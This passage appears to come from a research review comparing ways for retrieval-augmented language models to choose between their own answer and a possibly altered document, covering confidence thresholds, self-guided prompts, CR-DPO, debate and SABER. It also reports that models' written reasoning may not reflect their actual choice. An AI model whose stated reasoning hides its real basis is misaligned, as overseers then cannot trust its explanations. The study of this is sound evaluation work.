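Percentiles helped the two smaller models on average but made GPT-4o worse on every set. The improvements depend heavily on RedditQA, the smallest set. Without it, GPT-4o mini gains 0.4 points on average and Llama-3-8B loses 0.5. For all three models, the average with percentiles is also well below that of InternalConf with a tuned threshold.

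### What a percentile discards

A percentile shows how an answer ranks among other answers from the same source, but not how good that source is. Suppose a model becomes more accurate and all its internal confidences rise from between 40% and 80% to between 80% and 99%. If their order stays the same, so does every percentile, and the rule is no more likely to choose the model's own answer than before.

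Suppose this better-informed model is well calibrated and half the documents are wrong. An internal answer with 90% confidence might be at only the 20th percentile of internal answers, because most of the others have higher confidence. A context answer with 85% confidence might be at the 35th percentile of context answers. The raw rule keeps the internal answer, which has a 90% chance of being right. The percentile rule takes the document's answer, even though half the documents are wrong. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of failure, where even a low-ranking internal answer deserves more trust than a high-ranking context answer.

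The published averages fit this explanation. Dividing a model's accuracy with wrong documents by its internal accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of right internal answers the rule keeps:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal accuracy | 70.8% | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Right internal answers kept, raw probabilities | 81% | 45% | 46% |
| Right internal answers kept, percentiles | 65% | 67% | 73% |

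With raw probabilities, GPT-4o kept a far larger share of its right answers than the other two models. With percentiles, the three kept similar shares, and GPT-4o, although the best informed, kept the smallest. On TriviaQA, switching to percentiles lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with wrong documents from 75.3% to 48.7% and raised its accuracy with correct documents by less than 2 points.

The opposite mistake occurs when a model answers few questions correctly on its own. Some of its poor answers will always rank highly among the rest, and the rule keeps them over the document's answer. On ClashEval, using percentiles lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy with correct documents from 76.6% to 59.0% and raised its accuracy with wrong ones only from 17.6% to 19.7%.

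This also helps explain why the two studies disagree about ClashEval. Wu and colleagues gave equal weight to cases where only memory was right and cases where only the document was right. In the test by Huang and colleagues, when only one of the two was right, it was the document about 80% of the time for the two smaller models, so keeping more internal answers did much more harm. This doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell with both correct documents (from 77.0% to 71.7%) and wrong ones (from 39.0% to 35.0%). The difference in prompts may matter there. Huang and colleagues told the model to follow the document when producing the context answer, while Wu and colleagues used an ordinary prompt, which leaves the model some room to reject the document.

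### The 2026 re-test and the part played by refusals

Pham Van and Tran tested token probability correction again in October 2026, on 10,942 ClashEval pairs of questions and documents. The document was altered in 89% of the pairs. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a refusal counts as zero.

| Model and method | All documents | Unaltered | Altered |
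|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain reader | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, token probability correction | −55.9 | 76.6 | −72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plain reader | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, token probability correction | −47.7 | 87.8 | −65.1 |

The correction scores 15.7 points lower than the plain reader with Llama but 6.2 points higher with Qwen. The plain reader's prompt explicitly allows it to refuse, so the lower score with Llama doesn't necessarily mean the rule chooses badly. With altered documents, the Llama reader refused about 20% of the questions and got 84% of its answers wrong, which means it answered roughly 13% of all questions correctly and 67% incorrectly.

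If the correction never refused to answer, its score of −72.9 means it got 13.6% of questions right and 86.4% wrong. It would then have been right about as often as the plain reader, and its lower score would come entirely from answering wrongly where the reader refused. If it sometimes refused, it got less than 13.6% of questions right. The two methods also used different prompts, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

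An incomplete run shows how much missing answers can raise this score. The correction first appeared to score −46.3 with Llama, but 1,992 rows had failed, and the full run scored −55.9. If each failure counted as zero and the other rows were typical, −55.9 would become −45.7, close to the incomplete run's score.

The comparison also depends on how the program scores answers. Llama often wrote the drug's name before the dose, as in "Piqray | 300 MG", and the scoring program chosen before the test kept only the name. Scored this way, the plain reader got −70.2, about 14 points behind the correction. Pham Van and Tran noticed the problem after seeing the results and scored the whole answer instead, which put the plain reader ahead.

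## Fixed rules compared with letting the model weigh the evidence

A fixed rule doesn't account for whether the document's claim makes sense. The alternative is to warn the model that the document may be wrong and let it choose between its own answer and the document's. Huang and colleagues call this *self-guided confidence reasoning* and tested two forms of it on the same six question sets as the rules.

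In the *implicit form*, the model receives a single prompt with a warning that the document may not be trustworthy and an instruction to give the best answer based on its own knowledge and its judgement of the document. The model returns only the answer.

The *explicit form* takes three calls. The first two produce the internal answer and the context answer, as they do for a rule. The third prompt contains the question, both answers and the document, and asks the model to work through three steps:

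1. Explain how it reached its internal answer and how confident it is in it.
2. Check the document against the facts it used in the first step.
3. Decide which answer is more likely to be right, and write that answer alone on the last line.

### The better method depends on the model

The table gives the average situated faithfulness score, followed in brackets by accuracy with correct and with wrong documents.

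| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 51.7 (93.3 / 10.1) | 51.0 (91.8 / 10.2) |
| InternalConf, 50% threshold | 66.9 (81.4 / 52.5) | 58.7 (74.1 / 43.3) |
| Implicit form | 68.9 (91.6 / 46.2) | 55.7 (86.4 / 25.0) |
| Explicit form | 69.5 (87.1 / 51.9) | 53.5 (79.5 / 27.5) |

With GPT-4o mini, both forms of self-guided reasoning beat InternalConf, even when its thresholds are tuned and it reaches 67.8. With GPT-4o, the better form scores 78.1, which is 24.2 points above the ordinary prompt, while InternalConf scores 74.3, or 75.6 with tuned thresholds. With Llama-3-8B, InternalConf beats both forms.

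With GPT-4o, self-guided reasoning achieves about half of the possible gain over never using the document, compared with about a quarter for InternalConf.

With GPT-4o mini, the explicit form is nearly 6 points more accurate than InternalConf when the document is correct, and about as accurate when the document is wrong. This is probably because InternalConf keeps any wrong answer that has a high probability, while a model that has read a correct document can correct the mistake.

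The implicit warning protects somewhat less against wrong documents than the InternalConf rule does, but it loses very little accuracy when the document is correct. For GPT-4o mini, the ordinary prompt becomes more accurate than the implicit warning only when more than 95% of the documents are correct, whereas it overtakes InternalConf at about 78%. A developer with a fairly reliable collection therefore has a stronger case for using the implicit warning than for using InternalConf.

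The lead with GPT-4o mini varies across datasets, though. The implicit form beats InternalConf by 14.7 points on ClashEval but loses to it by 11.1 on TriviaQA. Without ClashEval, the implicit form's average is half a point below InternalConf's, while the explicit form's is still 1.7 points above it.

### Placing the question before the document

The implicit prompt also differs from the ordinary one in its order. It puts the question first, because Huang and colleagues had found in a preliminary test that this makes GPT-4o mini rely more on its own knowledge. These are the accuracies with wrong documents:

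| Order | TriviaQA | PopQA | RedditQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then document | 48.0 | 48.3 | 78.8 |
| Document, then question | 33.3 | 33.1 | 46.0 |

The first row almost exactly matches the implicit form's results in the main test, so the preliminary test probably used the same warning. If so, putting the question before the document accounts for a large part of the method's success. With the ordinary prompt, which has no warning and puts the document first, GPT-4o mini gets 12.3% right on TriviaQA. Adding the warning raises this to 33.3%, and then moving the question to the front raises it to 48.0%. On RedditQA, the order contributes about as much as the warning.

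This may be because a language model processes text from left to right, so when the question comes first, it can begin to form its own answer before it reaches the document's. The preliminary test used only wrong documents, so it does not show how much the change reduces accuracy when the document is right.

### Why Llama-3-8B does worse

Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to Llama-3-8B's weaker reasoning. Their example is a question about where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years. In the explicit form, Llama correctly lists the years he served in Chicago, but then writes that it has no information about him being mayor of another city and accepts the false document's answer, "Philadelphia". A model with stronger reasoning would have concluded from the 21 years in Chicago that the answer was Chicago.

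The scores fit this account. Llama's largest losses, 12 to 17 points behind InternalConf, are on RedditQA and TriviaQA, the two datasets its own knowledge covers best. On TriviaQA with wrong documents, it gets 34.0% right in the explicit form and 64.6% with InternalConf. On the other four datasets, both forms score within about 5 points of InternalConf.

But results from three models can't show that reasoning ability is the cause. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same company, know more than Llama-3-8B and were trained differently from it. Any trait that the two GPT models share and Llama lacks would explain the pattern equally well. The results do show that neither approach is best for every model.

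Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on checking claims against evidence. They measured how often true evidence corrected a wrong verdict and subtracted how often false evidence overturned a right one. The difference rose with model size and was clearly positive for the largest model. This supports the view that more capable models weigh evidence better, but larger models also know more, and the test used neither form of self-guided reasoning.

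### Training a model on its own good and bad arguments

If Llama-3-8B argues badly, training might help. Huang and colleagues' method, *CR-DPO*, builds pairs of arguments from the model's own output:

1. The model answers a training question without a document, and the program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the program supplies a correct document and asks the model to explain why the document is right. This is the preferred argument.
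3. The program then lies to the model, telling it that its own answer was right and the document wrong, and asks for an explanation of that. This is the rejected argument.
4. If the model's answer was right in the first place, the preferred argument defends it and the rejected one defends the document.
5. *Direct preference optimization*, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, makes the preferred argument more probable relative to the rejected one.

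The training data came from about 17,900 questions, with two pairs of arguments per question in the final version. Llama's score in the explicit form rose from 53.5 to 62.4, 3.7 points above InternalConf and 1.8 above InternalConf with tuned thresholds. Compared with InternalConf, the trained model gained 8 points with correct documents, reaching 82.5% accuracy, and lost only one point with wrong documents, where it was 42.3% accurate. GPT-4o mini has the same kind of advantage without training.

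The improvement also extended to the two datasets not used in training, with gains of 7.2 points on FreshQA and 4.6 on ClashEval. Fine-tuning on this scale probably adds few facts, so Llama must already have contained enough information to reject many of the false documents. On the Daley question, the trained model uses the dates of his term to reject Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, starting from a version with one pair of arguments per question:

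- Training on final answers without the arguments lowered the average score by 7.5 points.
- Training the model only to imitate the preferred arguments lowered it by 5.5 points.
- Training on TriviaQA alone lowered it by 4.5 points, and by 6.2 if GPT-4o wrote the arguments.

The last result is surprising because GPT-4o writes better arguments than Llama. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o's arguments rely on facts Llama hasn't learned, so imitating them trains Llama to make claims it has no basis for.

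The gain over a tuned threshold is small for the effort, since tuning requires no training and InternalConf doesn't generate an argument for every question.

Huang and colleagues recommend the explicit form where users need an explanation, but the model's written argument may not show why it made its choice. *Interpretability and Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought Under Knowledge Conflict* (2026) compared the reasoning of eight models on 200 questions under four prompts. When a model switched between following the document and trusting itself, its two written arguments were still 96% as similar as two that led to the same answer. With a fixed rule, by contrast, the recorded score and the threshold fully explain the choice.

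### A debate about the document, followed by a threshold

Some methods combine a rule with the model's judgement. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, developed one called SR-DCR, in which three copies of a model debate whether the document is reliable. The *defender* has the document and argues for its answer. The *critic* has only the question and argues for the internal answer. After each of six rounds, a *judge* reads the debate and decides whether the document is reasonable. The verdict that the judge settles on then goes into a fixed rule:

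- If the document is reasonable, return the context answer.
- If it is unreasonable and the internal confidence is at least 90%, return the internal answer.
- Otherwise, abstain.

Unlike in InternalConf, the threshold here applies only after the judge has rejected the document, and it determines whether the system gives the internal answer or no answer. If the confidence is calibrated, 90% is the right threshold when a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The rule also takes the document's answer whenever the judge finds the document plausible, however confident the model is in its own answer.

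The test used 600 ClashEval questions, half with correct documents and half with altered ones. For one question, the model has to give the year of a census that counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The right answer is 2006, and altered documents give 1966 or, less plausibly, 2106. The table shows accuracy averaged over correct and altered documents. The last column is for a system that uses the document's answer when the document is unaltered and the model's own answer when it is altered.

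| Model | Prompt with examples | Ordinary debate | SR-DCR | Perfect choice of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 73.8 |

SR-DCR beats the other two methods with four of the five models. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, it does worse than a simple prompt with a few examples, mostly because its accuracy with correct documents falls from 98.7% to 91.0%.

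GPT-4o's score is somewhat suspicious because it is slightly above that of a perfect choice. One harmless explanation is that the context answer comes from an ordinary prompt, so it can be right even when the document is wrong. But the score also seems to leave out some questions. Each level of distortion had 60 altered documents, yet GPT-4o's accuracy is 47.46% (28 out of 59) at one level and 47.37% (27 out of 57) at another. If the missing questions are those on which SR-DCR abstained, the comparison slightly overstates SR-DCR's performance.

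The main comparison also includes no rule that uses confidence alone, so it can't show how much the debate, which takes well over a dozen model calls, adds beyond the threshold.

In a more basic version, a judge picks the winner of a debate between the two answers. Longer debates favour the document even when it is wrong, so more deliberation can make a model easier to mislead. GPT-4o's accuracy with correct documents rose from 70.0% after one round to 96.0% after five, while its accuracy with altered documents fell from 57.3% to 45.3%. The effect was strongest when the documents contained only small errors. With the least altered documents, Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell from 46.7% after one round to 3.3% after five.

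### Separate estimates for the two answers

The rules choose between two answers, one of which has to be the final answer even if both look doubtful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, instead estimate separately whether each answer is right. Their system, SABER, leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small networks on its *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text:

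1. SABER records the model's hidden state after it reads only the question, as a sign of how well it knows the subject.
2. The model reasons its way to an answer several times from memory and several times from the document.
3. The model evaluates each piece of reasoning, and SABER averages the hidden states from these evaluations for each source.
4. One network estimates the probability that the internal answer is right, and the other does the same for the context answer. Both use the information from both sources.

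SABER compares each of the two estimates with a threshold. If only one estimate is above it, SABER returns the corresponding answer. If both are, it returns the answer with the higher estimate. If neither is, it either abstains or returns the answer with the higher estimate, depending on the developer's setting.

Training takes many labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right for about 69,000 pairs of questions and documents per model. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B when SABER always answers:

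| Method | ConFiQA | ConflictQA | ConflictBank | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 31.2 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 80.8 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 57.0 | 46.8 | 69.4 | 57.1 | 46.7 |
| Implicit form | 53.7 | 47.3 | 29.3 | 65.0 | 50.4 |
| Explicit form | 40.0 | 40.9 | 22.2 | 63.3 | 46.3 |
| Token probability correction | 55.1 | 47.0 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 51.7 |
| CR-DPO | 47.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
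| SABER | 58.4 | 53.5 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 52.1 |

SABER averages 65.9%. Choosing the better of the first two rows for each dataset would give 60.1%, so SABER gains from telling individual cases apart. ConflictBank contributes the largest share of that gain, a little over a third. CR-DPO averages 59.9% but beats SABER by 9 points on Natural Questions.

The two self-guided prompts do badly again with a small Llama model, averaging 49.1% and 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for token probability correction. The comparison did not include InternalConf. On ConflictBank, the explicit prompt was right in 23.8% of the cases where only the document was right and 28.7% of those where only the model's own answer was. Choosing between the two answers at random would have given 50% in both, so the model must often have picked the wrong one or given an answer that matched neither source.

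If SABER is allowed to abstain, the developer can raise the threshold to get fewer but more reliable answers. Zhu and colleagues found that, for any share of questions answered, SABER made fewer errors than prompts that let the model decline. But SABER needs access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. It also learns how reliable documents are from its training data and has no setting for the document reliability rate, so a developer whose documents are much more or less reliable than those in the training data would have to adjust SABER's estimates, as Pham Van and Tran's selector does.

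### Stable verdicts that are wrong

A model can be certain and mistaken, which is a weakness for both its own judgement and a confidence rule. Sun and colleagues measured how common this is using PAVE, a test in which seven models decide whether claims are true. Each model first judged each claim repeatedly without evidence, and a verdict counted as *stable* if every run agreed. The models then received evidence that contradicted their verdict. This evidence was true when the verdict was wrong and false when it was right.

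The first two columns of the table are shares of all claims. The last two show how often a model kept a stable right verdict despite false evidence, and how often it corrected a stable wrong verdict when given true evidence.

| Model | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Kept when right | Corrected when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60.8 | 32.2 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 19.2 | 56.3 | 43.7 |
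| Phi-4 | 22.6 | 19.3 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.6 | 10.9 | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.5 | 0.7 | 71.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 33.9 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

DeepSeek-v3 was stable but wrong on about 32% of the claims, which is more than a third of its stable verdicts. With self-consistency as the score, these errors all have 100% confidence, partly because of the low temperature of 0.3, so no threshold can separate them from the right answers. By the earlier threshold rule, evidence that is right more than about 65% of the time deserves more trust than DeepSeek-v3, even when the model's answers are unanimous.

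When shown true evidence, DeepSeek-v3 corrected only 41% of its stable errors, compared with 67% of its unstable ones. This supports getting the context answer from a separate prompt that tells the model to follow the document. A rule can then return the document's answer even if the model would otherwise have kept its own.

A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at weighing evidence either. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of the claims correctly and DeepSeek-v3 judged 64.2% correctly. Counting only the correct verdicts that the models kept after seeing false evidence, both scored about 45%.

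Sun and colleagues also tested 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, using only claims that the models got wrong without evidence. Llama-3-8B corrected 94.8% of its stable errors on these claims, compared with 30.8% on the older ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally learn new facts more readily than they revise old beliefs, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. But all the new claims were true, so a model that calls every claim true whenever it is given evidence would score 100%. Llama's high score may reflect that tendency rather than careful reading.

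### The rules and prompts tested again on fact-checking

Sun and colleagues then repeated the comparison between rules and self-guided reasoning on six models. The table gives accuracy averaged over true and false evidence. They tested InternalConf and token probability correction on only three of the models.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3-8B |
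|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit form | 52.7 | 55.5 | 36.7 | 53.9 | 18.4 | 55.2 |
| Explicit form | 59.2 | 46.3 | 14.6 | 21.4 | 62.2 | 35.6 |
| InternalConf | 48.0 | 55.9 | 34.3 | – | – | – |
| Token probability correction | 54.3 | 51.1 | 50.5 | – | – | – |
| InternalEval | 54.5 | 48.2 | 4.7 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| ContextEval | 61.1 | 59.6 | 19.0 | 61.5 | 47.2 | 58.1 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 61.3 | 58.0 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 58.1 | 62.1 |

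With GPT-4o mini, both self-guided forms again beat InternalConf, by 5 and 11 points. Neither approach has a clear advantage with Phi-4 or Mistral-7B. ContextEval, which was only average in the original test, is the best of the older methods for four of the six models.

With two possible verdicts, random guessing would give about 50%. Mistral-7B's 4.7% with InternalEval can hardly come from poor judgement, since reversing its verdicts would make it almost perfect. A more likely cause is that missing or unreadable verdicts were counted as errors. The same may be true of Gemini's 18.4% with the implicit form and Qwen's 21.4% with the explicit one. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the models weigh sources, but they show that a prompt that works for one model can fail completely for another.

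### Comparing how much the verdicts vary

Sun and colleagues' own method is another fixed rule. It compares how much a model's verdict varies from run to run with and without the evidence:

1. The model assesses the claim five times without the evidence and five times with it, and the program records the probability of "True" each time.
2. For each set of five, the program computes the entropy of the average probability and subtracts the average of the five entropies. This is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it is zero if all five probabilities are the same.
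3. It subtracts the divergence with the evidence from the divergence without it. If the result is at or below a threshold between −0.08 and −0.06, set on labelled claims, the rule keeps the model's own verdict. Otherwise it takes the verdict based on the evidence.

Suppose the probability of "True" is 90% in all five runs without evidence, so the first divergence is zero. With the evidence, it is 90% in three runs and 20% in two. The average probability is 62%, which has an entropy of 0.96 bits, while the entropies of the five runs average 0.57 bits. The second divergence is therefore 0.39. Subtracting it from the first gives −0.39, so the rule keeps the model's own verdict.

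Pham Van and Tran's proof that a divergence can't show which source is right doesn't apply to Sun and colleagues' method. The proof concerns the distance between the model's probabilities with and without the document, which swapping the two doesn't change. Sun and colleagues measure the variation within each source and subtract one measurement from the other, so swapping the sources changes the sign of the result.

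The proof doesn't apply to this method, but that doesn't make its signal reliable. If the evidence lowers the probability of "True" to 10% in all five runs, both divergences are zero and the rule follows the evidence, whether it is true or false. The method is closely related to token probability correction but uses stability instead of probability, and both fail when the model accepts a false document every time. The method's accuracy of 57% to 63% is the most consistent in the table but only modestly better than guessing.

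### Newer models, several documents and longer answers

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Lai and Huang provide some evidence on a newer one, GPT-5.1, using a prompt that contained a warning much like the implicit form's. The model still often gave the planted false answer, so a warning alone doesn't protect it either.

The tests are also simpler than many real uses. Huang and colleagues supplied one document at a time and asked for short answers. A search usually returns several documents, which may contradict each other and the model. A rule that chooses between one internal answer and one context answer must first combine the documents somehow, while a self-guided prompt can include them all. Sun and colleagues also left out evidence that contradicts itself.

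Fixed rules are harder to apply to long answers. If a model writes a biography from memory, a document may confirm the birthplace, correct the dates and wrongly change the profession. With a single confidence score for the whole text, a rule-based system would have to accept or reject all three together. To treat them differently, it would have to split the biography into separate claims and choose a source for each, whereas a model that weighs the evidence itself can combine the two sources as it writes. Huang and colleagues leave long answers and multiple documents to future work.
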